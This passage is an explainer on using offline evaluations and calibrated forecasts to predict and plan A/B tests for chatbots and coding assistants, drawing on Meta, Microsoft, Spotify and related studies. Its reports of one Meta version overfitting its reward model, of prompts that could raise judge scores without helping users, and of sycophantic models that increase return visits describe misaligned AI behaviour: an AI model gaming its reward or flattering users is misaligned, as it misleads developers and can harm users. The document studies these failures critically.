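*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, covering 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The work ran from January 2024 to April 2025, with seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. In each round, the researchers updated reward models with new preferences from annotators and used those models to improve the chatbot.

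They measured offline progress by *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a person preferred the new version's reply to the old one's, or a reward model scored it higher. A win rate of 50% means the two versions are equally good. Before launch, the newer version won 50.2–52.5% of comparisons judged by people and 53.6–57.6% of those scored by reward models. The reward models' margins over 50% were several times as large, as expected when developers have trained the chatbot to score well on them. The estimates from small A/B tests of three of these versions were also positive, though some of the intervals included zero.

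After launch, seven of the eight versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Nie and colleagues tracked *breadth*, which reflects how regularly users engaged during the week, and *depth*, the amount of engagement per user who engaged. Version 14 had the largest increase in breadth, at 8.8%, and its depth rose by 11.2%.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model for user traffic scored it higher 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. Yet breadth rose only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that they overfitted the chatbot to the reward model. The score for Love reactions had still predicted the online metric after training, but version 12's score did not.

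One reason may be that the reward models were inaccurate on new data. When tested on the next batch of annotations, a reward model chose the reply that annotators preferred only 56–62% of the time for logged conversations, and 50–55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, for conversations that annotators held with the chatbot themselves. Retraining with the new batch raised these figures to 72–74% and 63–67%. A reward model that is weeks out of date may therefore be unreliable for evaluating the latest chatbot, particularly after training has pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies.

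The researchers now try to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and the three versions after the failure increased engagement again. This is weak support for the threshold, because if seven in eight versions succeed anyway, three successes in a row will happen about two-thirds of the time. Version 12 had a win rate of only 43.7% under a separate reward model for internal traffic, which may be a better warning sign. A team with two reward models trained on different data can look for such disagreements before it runs an A/B test.

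Nie and colleagues report human win rates only for versions before launch and full-scale A/B tests only for versions after it. No version has both, so we can't tell from these results how well human preferences predict engagement. New features also affected engagement. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 let the chatbot decide to send images itself. Some of the growth in engagement would have happened even if the reward models had been useless.

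The project also tested classifiers of user reactions and found the same bias towards the ends of conversations that Han and colleagues had seen. Users often gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, and rarely gave one to a clarifying question. Nie and colleagues therefore used these classifiers to help select training examples, but not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

### Five benchmarks for GitHub Copilot

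Meta's researchers compared a few scores with a few outcomes. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a larger comparison, for a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. Microsoft entered 24 candidates in A/B tests and stopped four early, mostly because they were clearly worse than the existing system. The other 20 completed their tests, and the team compared the results with five offline benchmarks.

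The first phase of the project combined two editing models into one, and the second added code completion. The table shows some of the rank correlations, which measure how well two orderings agree. "Retained characters" are those that a user accepted and had not undone five minutes later.

| Offline measure | Online measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests: score on recorded editing sessions | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
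| Simulation Tests: same score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval: missing code filled in correctly | Retained characters | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind: number of times the model suggests nothing | Retained characters | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation: predicted acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves: 19 cases the model should pass | Retained characters | | 0.06 |

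The Pseudo-Online Evaluation is a form of counterfactual replay that uses recorded moments when a programmer accepted an earlier suggestion, rejected it or saw none. The candidate makes a new suggestion, and an LLM judge assesses it given the old suggestion and its outcome. Candidates that did better on this measure had fewer dismissals in both phases, which makes it the most promising of the five. But the 95% interval for the relationship with dismissals was −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and −0.92 to 0.34 in the second, which includes zero, and the measure had no consistent relationship with retained characters.

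No correlation in either phase passed Microsoft's correction for multiple tests, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the share of false findings among the results that pass. The published comparison has 32 correlations, so one or two would be expected to pass an ordinary 5% test by chance even if the benchmarks had no predictive value. With ten experiments, a correlation needs to be about 0.63 to pass a single test, and about 0.85 to be the only one of the 32 that passes the correction.

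The correlation that came closest was an unwelcome one between higher scores on the Simulation Tests and more dismissals. Higher-scoring candidates also showed users more suggestions, so the benchmark may partly measure how often a model makes a suggestion rather than whether users want it.

Microsoft's researchers describe the results as hypotheses, not "a validated offline ranking of online performance". The candidates had already passed offline screening, and they ran at different times with different software settings. The team had also used the Pseudo-Online samples to adjust the automatic grader, so that benchmark was not fully independent of the models' development. The researchers had no separate group of candidates on which to test the relationships.

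The benchmarks may still be useful despite the failure to pass. A true correlation of 0.6 for some pairing would be useful in practice, but ten experiments would rarely produce an observed correlation as high as 0.85.

A more basic limit is that a benchmark of the model alone gives the same score however the software around it changes. When Microsoft tested the final model alone, dismissals rose by 12.2% compared with the previous system. When it tested the same model with four changes to the editor software, they fell by 10.1%. Both estimates are imprecise, but one of the four changes, hiding suggestions the user had already ignored, cut dismissals by 22.4% in another test that kept the model fixed. The shop would miss such effects if it scored B's text but ignored how the website displays it.

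### What a correlation can hide

A low correlation may be due to noise in the A/B tests. In Microsoft's final model-only test, the change in dismissals had a margin of error of 12 percentage points, or a standard error of about 6. If the candidates' true effects also had a standard deviation of 6 points, half of the variance in the results would be noise. Even a perfect offline score would then have an expected correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with the results. Noise in the offline score would lower the correlation further.

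The same reasoning suggests that Meta's ten versions differed a great deal. With a million prompts in each arm, the measured change in Love reactions has a standard error of about 4.5%. If the earlier tests were that size, even a perfect offline score would be expected to reach a correlation of 0.95 only if the true changes had a standard deviation of around 14%.

Large differences are easier to rank than small ones. If a new group of candidates has only a fraction u of the original spread in scores, and the scorer's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls from r to

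ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

A correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.52 when the versions being compared have a fifth of the spread. The shop's prompts A and B may well be closer together than most pairs of Meta's versions, so the shop should not expect a correlation as high as Meta's. Screening candidates offline before the A/B test also reduces the spread, because the worst ones are never tested live.

Selection can also make a scorer look better than it is. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the new version wins most tests in published collections of web page A/B tests, so a judge that always prefers the new version would be right about 75–85% of the time. Similarly, a scorer that predicted higher engagement for every public version of Meta's character model would have been right seven times out of eight.

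Reporting only the best of several scores also makes offline evaluation look more predictive than it is. In *A/B Agent* (2026), which describes a system that proposes strategies for A/B tests, an LLM rated strategies on five qualities and overall. The "correctness" rating had the highest correlation with online results, at 0.742, compared with 0.668 for the overall rating. Unless a team chose correctness before seeing the results, part of that difference may be due to chance.

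A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they match. If every offline forecast were exactly twice the real gain, the correlation would be 1. It would also be 1 if every forecast were five points too high, even though a candidate that lost three points online would have been forecast to gain two. The shop needs to know whether B is better than A and whether the gain is worth the cost of the extra order lookups, and it can't learn either from a correlation.

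For this reason, Li and colleagues count correct and wrong-direction calls instead of relying on correlation. Even with this measure, a good result on completed tests does not guarantee a good result on later ones. Their raw engagement score reached an F1 of 75.8% on a set of completed experiments that included some used in development, but only 34.3% on experiments that ran later.

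## Predictions fixed before the A/B test began

The raw engagement score failed on the later experiments, but Li and colleagues had already fitted a map from offline differences to online effects and frozen it before those experiments began. Their audit, published in September 2026, covers 489 contrasts from 27 experiments on Meta's multi-turn assistant. The main test uses the 113 contrasts from the last eight experiments, where the calibrated predictions reached an F1 of 81.1%.

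### From replies to a predicted effect

The candidate and the control version each answer the same 4,832 fixed prefixes. The classifier described earlier then scores each reply for the chance of a return visit within six hours. The difference between the two average scores is the raw score for that contrast. The map then turns it into a predicted change in engagement:

predicted effect = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄).

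Here z₁ is the raw score and d is a constant that depends on the length of the A/B test. Meta sorts its models into capability tiers, and z₂ records only whether the candidate's tier is above, below or equal to the control's. The other two features are probably how heavily formatted and how long the replies are, since the paper's supplement mentions "formatting-density and output-token features". Li and colleagues withhold all the coefficients.

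Suppose β₁ is 2, a drop of one tier contributes −2.6, the other features are equal in both arms, and d is 1. A candidate that is one tier lower but leads by 0.5 on the raw score then has a predicted effect of 2 × 0.5 − 2.6 = −1.6. The formula has no constant term, so the predicted effect is zero when all four features are equal in both arms.

To choose the features, the team compared 32 versions of the map on 552 contrasts from 19 past experiments. For each version, it found the smallest margin around the predictions that would make them overlap at least 90% of the A/B intervals. It kept the version that needed the smallest margin on the worse of two sets of experiments. Learning from past A/B tests has precedents. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a large collection of tests on a recommendation system to build a short-term substitute for a slow metric, after estimating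 how much of each measured effect was noise.

Each prediction also has a bootstrap interval, computed from 10,000 random redraws of the prefixes, all put through the same frozen map. The system abstains if this interval includes zero. The interval shows whether a different sample of prefixes might have changed the sign, but it leaves out error in the map. When the shop calibrated its judge on 100 expert labels, map error made up nearly all of the uncertainty.

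### Three alignments

Li and colleagues argue that such a prediction can fail at any of three links.

The classifier's predictions have to track what the A/B test measures. The label is one user's return within six hours, while the outcome is the change in engagement across a whole arm over seven days. Even a plausible label can improve while the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave Bing search users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues recommend tracking sessions per user instead, which is closer to Meta's label.

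The classifier's scores must reflect real differences between candidates, including kinds of reply the logged assistant never wrote. High accuracy on held-out logs does not show that they do.

For results on the test cases to carry over to the experiment, the prefixes, the number of turns, the averaging and the map have to preserve the differences that appear in live traffic. Simulated turns and the choice of where to cut the conversation, both described earlier, can affect whether they do.

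The order matters when looking for faults because, according to Li and colleagues, later calibration cannot repair a bad label or a bad scorer. But they did not test the labels and the scorer separately. The audit measures only how often the final predictions agree with the A/B tests.

### Counting right and wrong calls

Li and colleagues sort every contrast by whether the system made a decisive call and whether the A/B test showed a clear effect, meaning one whose 95% interval excludes zero. The table shows the results for the main test.

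| Offline call | A/B result | Calibrated | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Clear, same direction | 58 | 24 |
| Decisive | Clear, opposite direction | 0 | 31 |
| Decisive | Unclear | 17 | 17 |
| Abstained | Clear | 10 | 13 |
| Abstained | Unclear | 28 | 28 |

The calibrated system made 75 decisive calls, of which 58 were correct, so its precision is 58/75, or 77.3%. The A/B tests showed 68 clear effects, so its recall is 58/68, or 85.3%. Combining the two gives

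F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

For the raw score, the same calculation gives 2 × 24 / (72 + 68) = 34.3%. Tossing a coin for each of the 113 contrasts would get about 34 of the 68 clear effects right and score about 38%, so the raw score did slightly worse than chance.

This scoring is strict about the 17 calls where the A/B test was unclear, since some of those effects may be real but too small for the test to detect. Li and colleagues also report a version that gives partial credit equal to the share of the A/B interval on the predicted side. For example, a predicted gain earns 0.8 if the interval runs from −1 to +4. On the 286 contrasts that predate the freeze or overlap with development, partial credit raises precision from 82.9% to 94.0%. But this version is generous, because an interval from −2.5 to +2.5 would earn 0.5 even though it supports neither direction.

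Abstaining prevents some serious mistakes. On the same 286 contrasts, the raw score predicted the wrong direction 18 times when every contrast required a prediction and 8 times when abstaining was allowed, compared with 2 times for the calibrated system.

### The tier reversal

Nearly all of the improvement came from contrasts between models in different tiers. The table splits all 489 contrasts by tier and by period. "First batch" means the 90 contrasts from the five experiments run between the freeze and the main test.

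| Contrasts | Number | Clear A/B effects | Raw: correct / wrong direction | Calibrated: correct / wrong direction | F1, raw | F1, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers, earlier | 75 | 74 | 57 / 6 | 72 / 0 | 82.6% | 98.6% |
| Different tiers, first batch | 22 | 22 | 0 / 22 | 22 / 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Different tiers, main test | 35 | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same tier, earlier | 211 | 113 | 84 / 2 | 83 / 2 | 71.8% | 72.8% |
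| Same tier, first batch | 68 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Same tier, main test | 78 | 33 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

In the first batch, the raw score favoured the candidate in all 22 contrasts between tiers, but the A/B test showed a loss in every one. The tier feature moved each prediction by about 2.6 on the map's scale, enough to reverse it. All 22 predictions were wrong again when Li and colleagues removed that feature, but stayed correct when they removed the classifier instead.

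*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a scorer can reverse the sign of a real effect if it is less accurate on one arm than the other. Something similar may have happened here, although the audit does not establish why the classifier overrated these candidates. The fault was already visible before the freeze. In the eight earlier contrasts between tiers where the classifier favoured the candidate most strongly, it made seven decisive calls, and six were in the wrong direction. The map could therefore learn the correction from past experiments, but it could not have corrected a fault that first appeared after the freeze.

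The reversal also complicates the rule that calibration cannot repair a bad scorer. The classifier got the direction wrong, but the calibration map still produced the right prediction because it gave the tier label enough weight to outweigh the classifier's score. This is a legitimate solution for a team that only wants to know which model users will prefer, although the correct direction came from the tier label.

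Across all three periods, the calibrated system made 127 decisive calls about models in different tiers, all of them correct. These were easy cases, since 131 of the 132 contrasts had a clear effect. A team might have done as well by assuming that the tier that usually won would win again. Li and colleagues reply that a map with only the tier feature would have been unusable because it would always have abstained. Its predictions in the first batch were about 2.6 in size, smaller than the margin of 3.2 that its past errors required. But they did not apply a margin for past errors to the full map, whose intervals reflect only the choice of prefixes.

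### Comparisons within one tier

The shop's prompts A and B run on the same model, so the tier feature would be zero, and the relevant F1 scores are 66.7% for the calibrated system and 63.0% for the raw score. The 3.7-point gain comes from two extra correct calls, 25 instead of 23. When Li and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points. On the earlier same-tier contrasts, the gain was 1.0 point and ranged from −6.5 to 9.9. The audit therefore does not establish that calibration helps within a tier.

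The same-tier results look even weaker with the first batch included. In that batch, the calibrated system made 12 decisive same-tier predictions, and the A/B tests confirmed none of them. It also missed the only clear effect. Over both batches after the freeze, the A/B tests confirmed 25 of its 54 decisive same-tier predictions, and its F1 was 56.8%, against 54.8% for the raw score. If a shop's system were as good as Meta's, the A/B test would have a roughly even chance of confirming a decisive prediction for prompt B.

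Neither score called the wrong direction within a tier after the freeze. This is encouraging, but only 25 calibrated calls could be checked against a clear A/B result. Even if those calls were independent, a score with a true error rate of 11% would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 25 calls.

The headline figure of 81.1% combines these modest results with the nearly perfect ones between tiers. Such pooling can mislead. Schultzberg gives an example in which two kinds of change show strong agreement when pooled, although neither shows any on its own. Meta uses its system mainly to choose between training checkpoints and to tune system prompts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that both uses mostly involve models in the same tier.

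### How many independent comparisons there were

The eight experiments in the main test supplied 36, 28, 21, 15, 10, 1, 1 and 1 contrasts. These are the numbers of pairs that 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 2, 2 and 2 arms can form, so the audit probably compares every pair of arms within each experiment. If so, many of the contrasts follow from others. For example, if version B beats A by one point and C beats B by two, C must beat A by three. Nine arms form 36 pairs but have only eight independent differences, and all 113 contrasts together would contain only 33 independent differences.

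The wrong-direction predictions in the first batch fit this reading. The five experiments had 55, 28, 3, 3 and 1 contrasts, which would mean 11, 8, 3, 3 and 2 arms if every pair was compared. They had 10, 7, 2, 2 and 1 wrong predictions, in each case one fewer than the number of arms. This would happen if each experiment included a single arm from another tier and the raw score ranked it wrongly against every other arm. All 22 wrong predictions would then come from five arms, some of which might have been the same model.

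To allow for this dependence, Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments. In the main test, this gave a range of 30.8 to 68.3 points for the improvement in F1 from calibration. But *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, warns that when groups differ in size, the largest may be over- or under-represented in such samples. Here the largest experiment supplied about a third of the contrasts, and 34% of the samples would omit it. Li and colleagues therefore do not present their ranges as confidence intervals for future experiments.

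The improvement was not limited to one experiment, however, as calibration raised F1 by between 20.9 and 88.9 points in all five experiments that had more than one contrast. Giving each of the eight experiments equal weight lowers the calibrated F1 to 63.0%, compared with 16.0% for the raw score. That calibrated average somewhat understates performance, because it includes a zero for an experiment in which the only contrast had no clear effect and the system correctly abstained.

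### Other evaluators and smaller maps

Meta's teams also used other offline evaluators, both LLM judges and rule-based checks. Li and colleagues compared five of these with their own system on 157 contrasts from seven experiments. The calibrated system reached an F1 of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the raw score and 46.7% for the best of the five. The other four scored between 0% and 45.8%.

The calibrated system's lead of 25.7 points (range 10.7 to 40.3) is large, but the comparison was uneven because only that system used the tier label and a map fitted to past A/B tests. Its raw score led the best alternative by 8.3 points, with a range that included zero. Meta would have to fit a map for each evaluator to find out whether a return classifier is a better starting point than an LLM judge. Two of the five evaluators also had only approximate scores, which Li and colleagues recovered from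 screenshots with text-recognition software.

They also fitted smaller versions of the map on earlier experiments and tested them on 84 contrasts from four others. These contrasts included 62 clear effects. The average error is measured on the map's own scale.

| Features | Decisive calls | F1 | Wrong-direction calls | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | 21 | 48.2% | 0 | 1.72 |
| Classifier | 35 | 63.9% | 3 | 1.49 |
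| Classifier and tier | 41 | 77.7% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, tier and formatting | 47 | 82.6% | 0 | 0.54 |
| All four | 64 | 87.3% | 0 | 0.56 |

The classifier was useful here, unlike in the first batch. Combining it with the tier label cut the average error to less than half that of either feature alone. The other two features hardly changed the error. The full map had a higher F1 because it made more calls. Part of that difference is due to its intervals, since the smaller maps had to clear a margin based on their past errors. The classifier alone reached an F1 of 80.0% on the largest of the four experiments but 28.6% on the next largest.

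A further analysis gives a rough idea of how many past A/B tests a team needs. At 12 successive points in Meta's records, Li and colleagues chose and fitted a simplified map using only the experiments before that point, then predicted the next one. Over all 254 contrasts, the F1 was 72.8%, with 14 wrong-direction calls. Three of these occurred when the map was fitted to four earlier experiments, and 11 when it was fitted to six. There were none in the 154 contrasts predicted from seven or more. Because a single experiment accounts for most of the errors, seven is not a general threshold, but a team with two or three completed tests could not expect a reliable map.

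### What Meta fixed in advance

Li and colleagues froze the map and generated the replies before any user saw the candidates. They later extracted the formatting and length features for the first batch from the saved replies. The map and replies had already determined those predictions, so they were fixed in advance even though not all of them had been calculated.

Li and colleagues did not fix the analysis in advance. They built the tables from a copy of the data after the outcomes were known, and only then decided to split the results by tier. The A/B results could therefore have influenced which comparisons the paper emphasizes, though not the predictions themselves. The team limited this risk by including every eligible contrast from each batch, and the main test repeated a reversal that had already appeared in the first batch. OpenAI went further with its GPT-5.4 forecasts by publicly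 filing both the predictions and the statistical tests beforehand.

Outsiders also cannot check how well the map predicts the size of an effect, because Li and colleagues withhold the coefficients and compare predictions on a three-day scale with outcomes over seven days. The mismatch seems to matter less for the direction of an effect, since among the 286 earlier contrasts, no effect that was clear after both three and seven days changed sign. But a team also needs to know the size to decide whether a better prompt is worth its extra cost.

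### Return visits as the target

Even a perfect forecast of engagement could favour a harmful change. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o. They instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as justified and others' as unjustified. Those who received approval rated themselves 13% more likely than the others to use the model again for similar questions, but 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The study had no neutral model, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism, and it measured intentions rather than return visits. Still, a classifier trained on return visits could easily learn to reward approval.

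When OpenAI A/B tested a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, users were more likely to come back daily to that version than to the alternatives, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). If an offline system had predicted this before the test, the prediction would have been correct under Meta's scoring.

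Li and colleagues say that engagement does not measure user welfare, and that a return within six hours may mean the assistant was useful or that it was not. They recommend using the predictions only to decide which candidates to test first, and leaving launch decisions to A/B tests and human review. At the shop, a customer who writes again within six hours has probably not found her parcel, so an early return would usually be a bad sign. The shop would need a different label, such as no further message about the same order within a week, and enough of its own past A/B tests to fit a new map.

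## Choosing which changes need an A/B test

Meta uses A/B tests to decide what to launch, but a team that rewrites its prompt every week can't run a full test of each version. The number of tests it can run depends mainly on how small an effect it wants to detect.

### What a light test can detect

Suppose 10% of the shop's customers write again about the same order within a week, and the team hopes prompt B will lower that figure. With n customers in each arm, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the base rate. Teams usually want an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. For that, the true difference δ must be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that four results in five do so. Solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/δ². Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe the rounded version as a widely used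 rule of thumb:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ².

Detecting a one-point change therefore takes about 14,400 customers per arm, and detecting a two-point change takes about 3,600. The table gives the total for both arms. It also covers the case where the shop gives B to only 5% of customers, as a cautious team might, and compares them with everyone else.

| Change to detect | Customers needed, half on B | Customers needed, 5% on B |
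|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 115,200 | 606,000 |
| 1 point | 28,800 | 152,000 |
| 2 points | 7,200 | 37,900 |
| 5 points | 1,150 | 6,060 |

Assigning only 5% of customers to B multiplies the total needed by 5.3 compared with an even split, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller arm. At 10,000 customers a month, the shop would need almost three months to detect a one-point change with an even split and 15 months with 5% on B.

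If the test admits customers for only a week, it can reliably detect a change of about 3.4 points with an even split, or nearly 8 points with a 5% share. The shop must then wait another week to see whether the last customers write again. The test would catch a prompt that breaks something for many people, but if it found no significant difference, the shop would still know little about whether B is better or slightly worse.

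A significant result from a test this small is also likely to overstate the true gain. With 1,250 customers per arm, the standard error is 1.2 points, so only a measured gain of at least 2.4 points is significant. If B's true gain is one point, any significant measured gain will be more than twice the true gain.

### Early stopping and guardrails

A team that checks the results every day and stops at the first significant one will often stop because of random variation. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Sequential tests prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. How much extra data they need depends on how much flexibility the team wants in when and how often it checks.

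*Group sequential* tests allow a planned number of checks and need only a few percent more customers than a test with a single check, according to Schultzberg's *What Makes a Good Sample Size Calculator?*. *Always-valid* tests let the team stop at any time, but under common settings their planned sample is 2.5 times the ordinary one, according to Schultzberg's *Accurate Sample Size for Always-Valid Inference* (2026). For a one-point change, that would be 36,000 customers per arm, although the test may end much sooner if the effect is large. The shop could reasonably plan two or three checks and use a group sequential test.

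Stopping early also biases the estimated effect, because a test is most likely to stop when chance has made the effect look large. Spotify's *Fixed-Power Designs* describes an alternative in which the team sets the sample size during the test. The team monitors only how much the outcome varies and uses that to calculate how many customers it needs, without looking at which prompt is winning.

The sample must also be large enough for the *guardrail metrics*, outcomes that must not get worse while the team tries to improve something else. The shop might require that satisfaction fall by no more than a point and that mistaken refunds not rise. According to Schultzberg, the median experiment at Spotify has two success metrics and four guardrails, as well as company-wide checks.

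B must pass every guardrail, so the chances of passing multiply. If B is harmless and each of four independent guardrails has an 80% chance of confirming this, all four will do so only 41% of the time. Raising the joint chance to 80% requires about 95% for each guardrail, which takes roughly 70% more customers. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* recommends writing down the full decision rule before the test, because the usual corrections for multiple metrics implicitly assume that the team will ship if any one metric improves.

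### Ship, drop or test

A team with enough past A/B tests can use them to decide which new candidates need one. Suppose a larger retailer has tested many prompt changes and uses the results to forecast online gains from offline ones. For one candidate, it forecasts a gain of +0.8 points, meaning that the share of customers who write again falls by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zero is then 1.6 standard deviations below the forecast, so under a normal distribution the chance of harm is about 5%. For another candidate with a forecast of +0.2 and the same standard deviation, the chance is about 34%. If the retailer accepts a 10% risk of harm, it can ship the first candidate without an A/B test but should test the second.

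Schultzberg develops this reasoning into a general rule. The team collects past changes of one kind, each with a measured offline effect and a measured online effect. For a new change with offline effect x, the forecast online effect is

m(x) = μ_Y + b(x − μ_S),

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average offline and online effects of the past changes, and b is the online gain to expect from each extra point offline. The team ships the change if the chance of no gain or a loss is at most α, drops it if the chance of a gain is at most α, and tests everything in between.

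In the support-agent example, past changes raised the resolution rate by 0.05 points on average, and the squared correlation between true offline and online effects is 0.6. The slope b is about 0.09, so an offline gain of 3 points gives a forecast online gain of only 0.28 points, with a spread of 0.22. At α = 10%, the team ships changes with an offline gain above 2.94 points and drops those below −3.02. Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes, drops 6%, and still needs to A/B test the other 80%, even though the offline score is quite a good predictor.

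The rule for dropping changes seems too cautious. Shipping a bad prompt harms customers, whereas dropping a good one only loses a small gain, and the team can soon write another. If the team accepted a 30% chance of dropping a useful change, it could drop every change below about −1.3 points, or 22% of the total. The rule also treats a loss of 0.01 points like a loss of two points, so a team should check the size of the possible harm as well as its probability.

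The past changes must be of the same kind as the new one. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the squared correlation was 0.72 for a class that resembles prompt changes, 0.02 for one that resembles model swaps, and 0.27 for the two pooled. When a rule fitted to the pooled data was applied to the model-swap class, 10.6% of its releases were errors, against a target of 5%. Meta's frozen predictions likewise did much better across model tiers than within a single tier.

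### Noise in both measures

Noise in the measured offline and online effects makes their correlation look weaker than it is, but a team can correct for this. In the support-agent example, the true offline effects have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09. The covariance between the two is about 0.465, and independent noise doesn't change it on average. The raw squared correlation is therefore

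0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24.

The team can estimate the noise variance from the tests' standard errors and subtract it, which gives 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

The team must then allow for noise in the new candidate's own offline score, which they can reduce by replaying more prefixes but not by using more past tests. The shipping threshold is 5.18 points when the standard error of the offline effect is 2 points, 2.94 when it is 1 point, and 2.36 when it is half a point.

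More prefixes can't correct a judge whose error rates differ between the two prompts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of A's good replies but only 87% of B's, and fails 95% of the bad replies from both. If B truly raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, the measured share will fall by 0.25 points. A larger sample would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Expert labels on replies from both prompts can reveal the difference in error rates, as in the transport audit.

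The main practical obstacle is having too few past tests. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% target, the rate of mistaken releases averaged about 3%, but the resulting rule exceeded the target in 20% of simulated histories with 100 past tests and 6% of those with 400. Meta's audit covered 27 experiments, and the shop may have five. Schultzberg's simulations also assumed that the effects follow a normal distribution. When one change in five came from a hidden second group with a weaker relationship, 26% of releases were mistakes under a 10% target, although the estimated correlation was nearly right.

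On real data, the rule can correctly require an A/B test for every change. Schultzberg applied it to 183 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy archive, using GPT-4o-mini to rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The corrected squared correlation with clicks was 0.02. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so every headline needed an A/B test. Clarity was perhaps an unpromising predictor of clicks, since vague headlines can attract them, but a team couldn't be sure of that without the past experiments.

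### Audit experiments

A team that adopts such a rule stops collecting the evidence needed to check whether the rule still works. In the support-agent example, the team runs A/B tests only for changes with offline effects between about −3 and +3 points. If developers learn to write prompts that raise the judge's scores without helping customers, most of the damage will come from changes that score above +3, which the team no longer tests.

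Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on some of the changes that the rule would ship. The team must choose them at random, because results from only the releases that worried it would not represent the rest.

In a simulation, a team considers 150 changes per period, and midway through, large offline gains stop producing online gains. Without audits, the team ships about 19 changes per period, and about six of them do harm, three times the promised rate. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of releases detects it in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods.

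That is fast for a company that releases 19 such changes per period, but the alarm still takes about 27 audits. A company that releases one prompt a month without a test would need more than five years to run that many audits, so it is probably better off testing every change that matters. Audits needn't delay a release, since the team can give B to most customers immediately and keep a small group on A. However, a small group makes each audit less precise, for the same reason that a 5% trial of B is less precise.

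### Adding a short test to a forecast

The retailer's second candidate had a forecast of +0.2 with a spread of 0.5, which is too uncertain to ship. Suppose the retailer tests it for a week and measures a change of −0.1 points with a standard error of 0.4. With a 10% base rate, this takes about 11,250 customers per arm. The retailer can combine the two estimates by weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty:

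- The forecast gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4.
- The test gets a weight of 1/0.4² = 6.25.
- The combined estimate is (4 × 0.2 − 6.25 × 0.1)/10.25 = +0.02.
- Its spread is 1/√10.25 = 0.31.

The chance of harm is now about 48%, so the combined evidence still does not show which prompt is better. The true effect is probably between −0.6 and +0.6 points, so the wrong choice would probably lose no more than 0.6 points. If B's extra order lookups are expensive, the retailer can reasonably keep A. If B is cheaper, the retailer may want a longer test to rule out a small loss.

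The same result of −0.1 would also have cast doubt on the first candidate. Combining it with the forecast of +0.8 gives an estimate of +0.25 and raises the chance of harm from 5% to 21%.

The calculation is reliable only if the spread of 0.5 includes every source of error in past forecasts. The intervals on Meta's frozen predictions would be too narrow because they reflect only the choice of prefixes. The spread also determines how informative the forecast is. At 0.5, the forecast is as informative as an A/B test with 7,200 customers per arm, so it saves a useful amount of testing but doesn't replace a large test.

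### The best of twenty prompts

Offline scores make it easy to try many prompts, but the winner's score will usually be too high. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts whose offline scores have independent errors. On average, the best-scoring prompt will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, because the team chose it for its high score.

In Schultzberg's support-agent example, an average change has a true offline effect of 0.5 points, measured with a standard error of 1 point. One such change would pass the 2.94-point shipping threshold by luck less than 1% of the time, but the best of 20 would pass about 14% of the time. The rule discounts high scores by an amount learned from past changes, whose true effects varied a lot. The true effects of 20 rewordings of one prompt probably vary much less, so more of the winner's lead is luck and the discount is too small.

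The simplest remedy is to score the winner and prompt A again on prefixes that weren't used to select the winner. All 20 prompts should also be tested on the same prefixes in the first round, because a batch of easy questions then raises every score, and part of the error cancels when the prompts are compared. Fresh prefixes remove the effect of luck on the selection, but not the effect of a judge's preference for, say, cheerful goodbyes, which will affect the second round too. Detecting this overoptimisation problem takes a different scorer, expert labels or an A/B test.

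### Smaller tests through overlap

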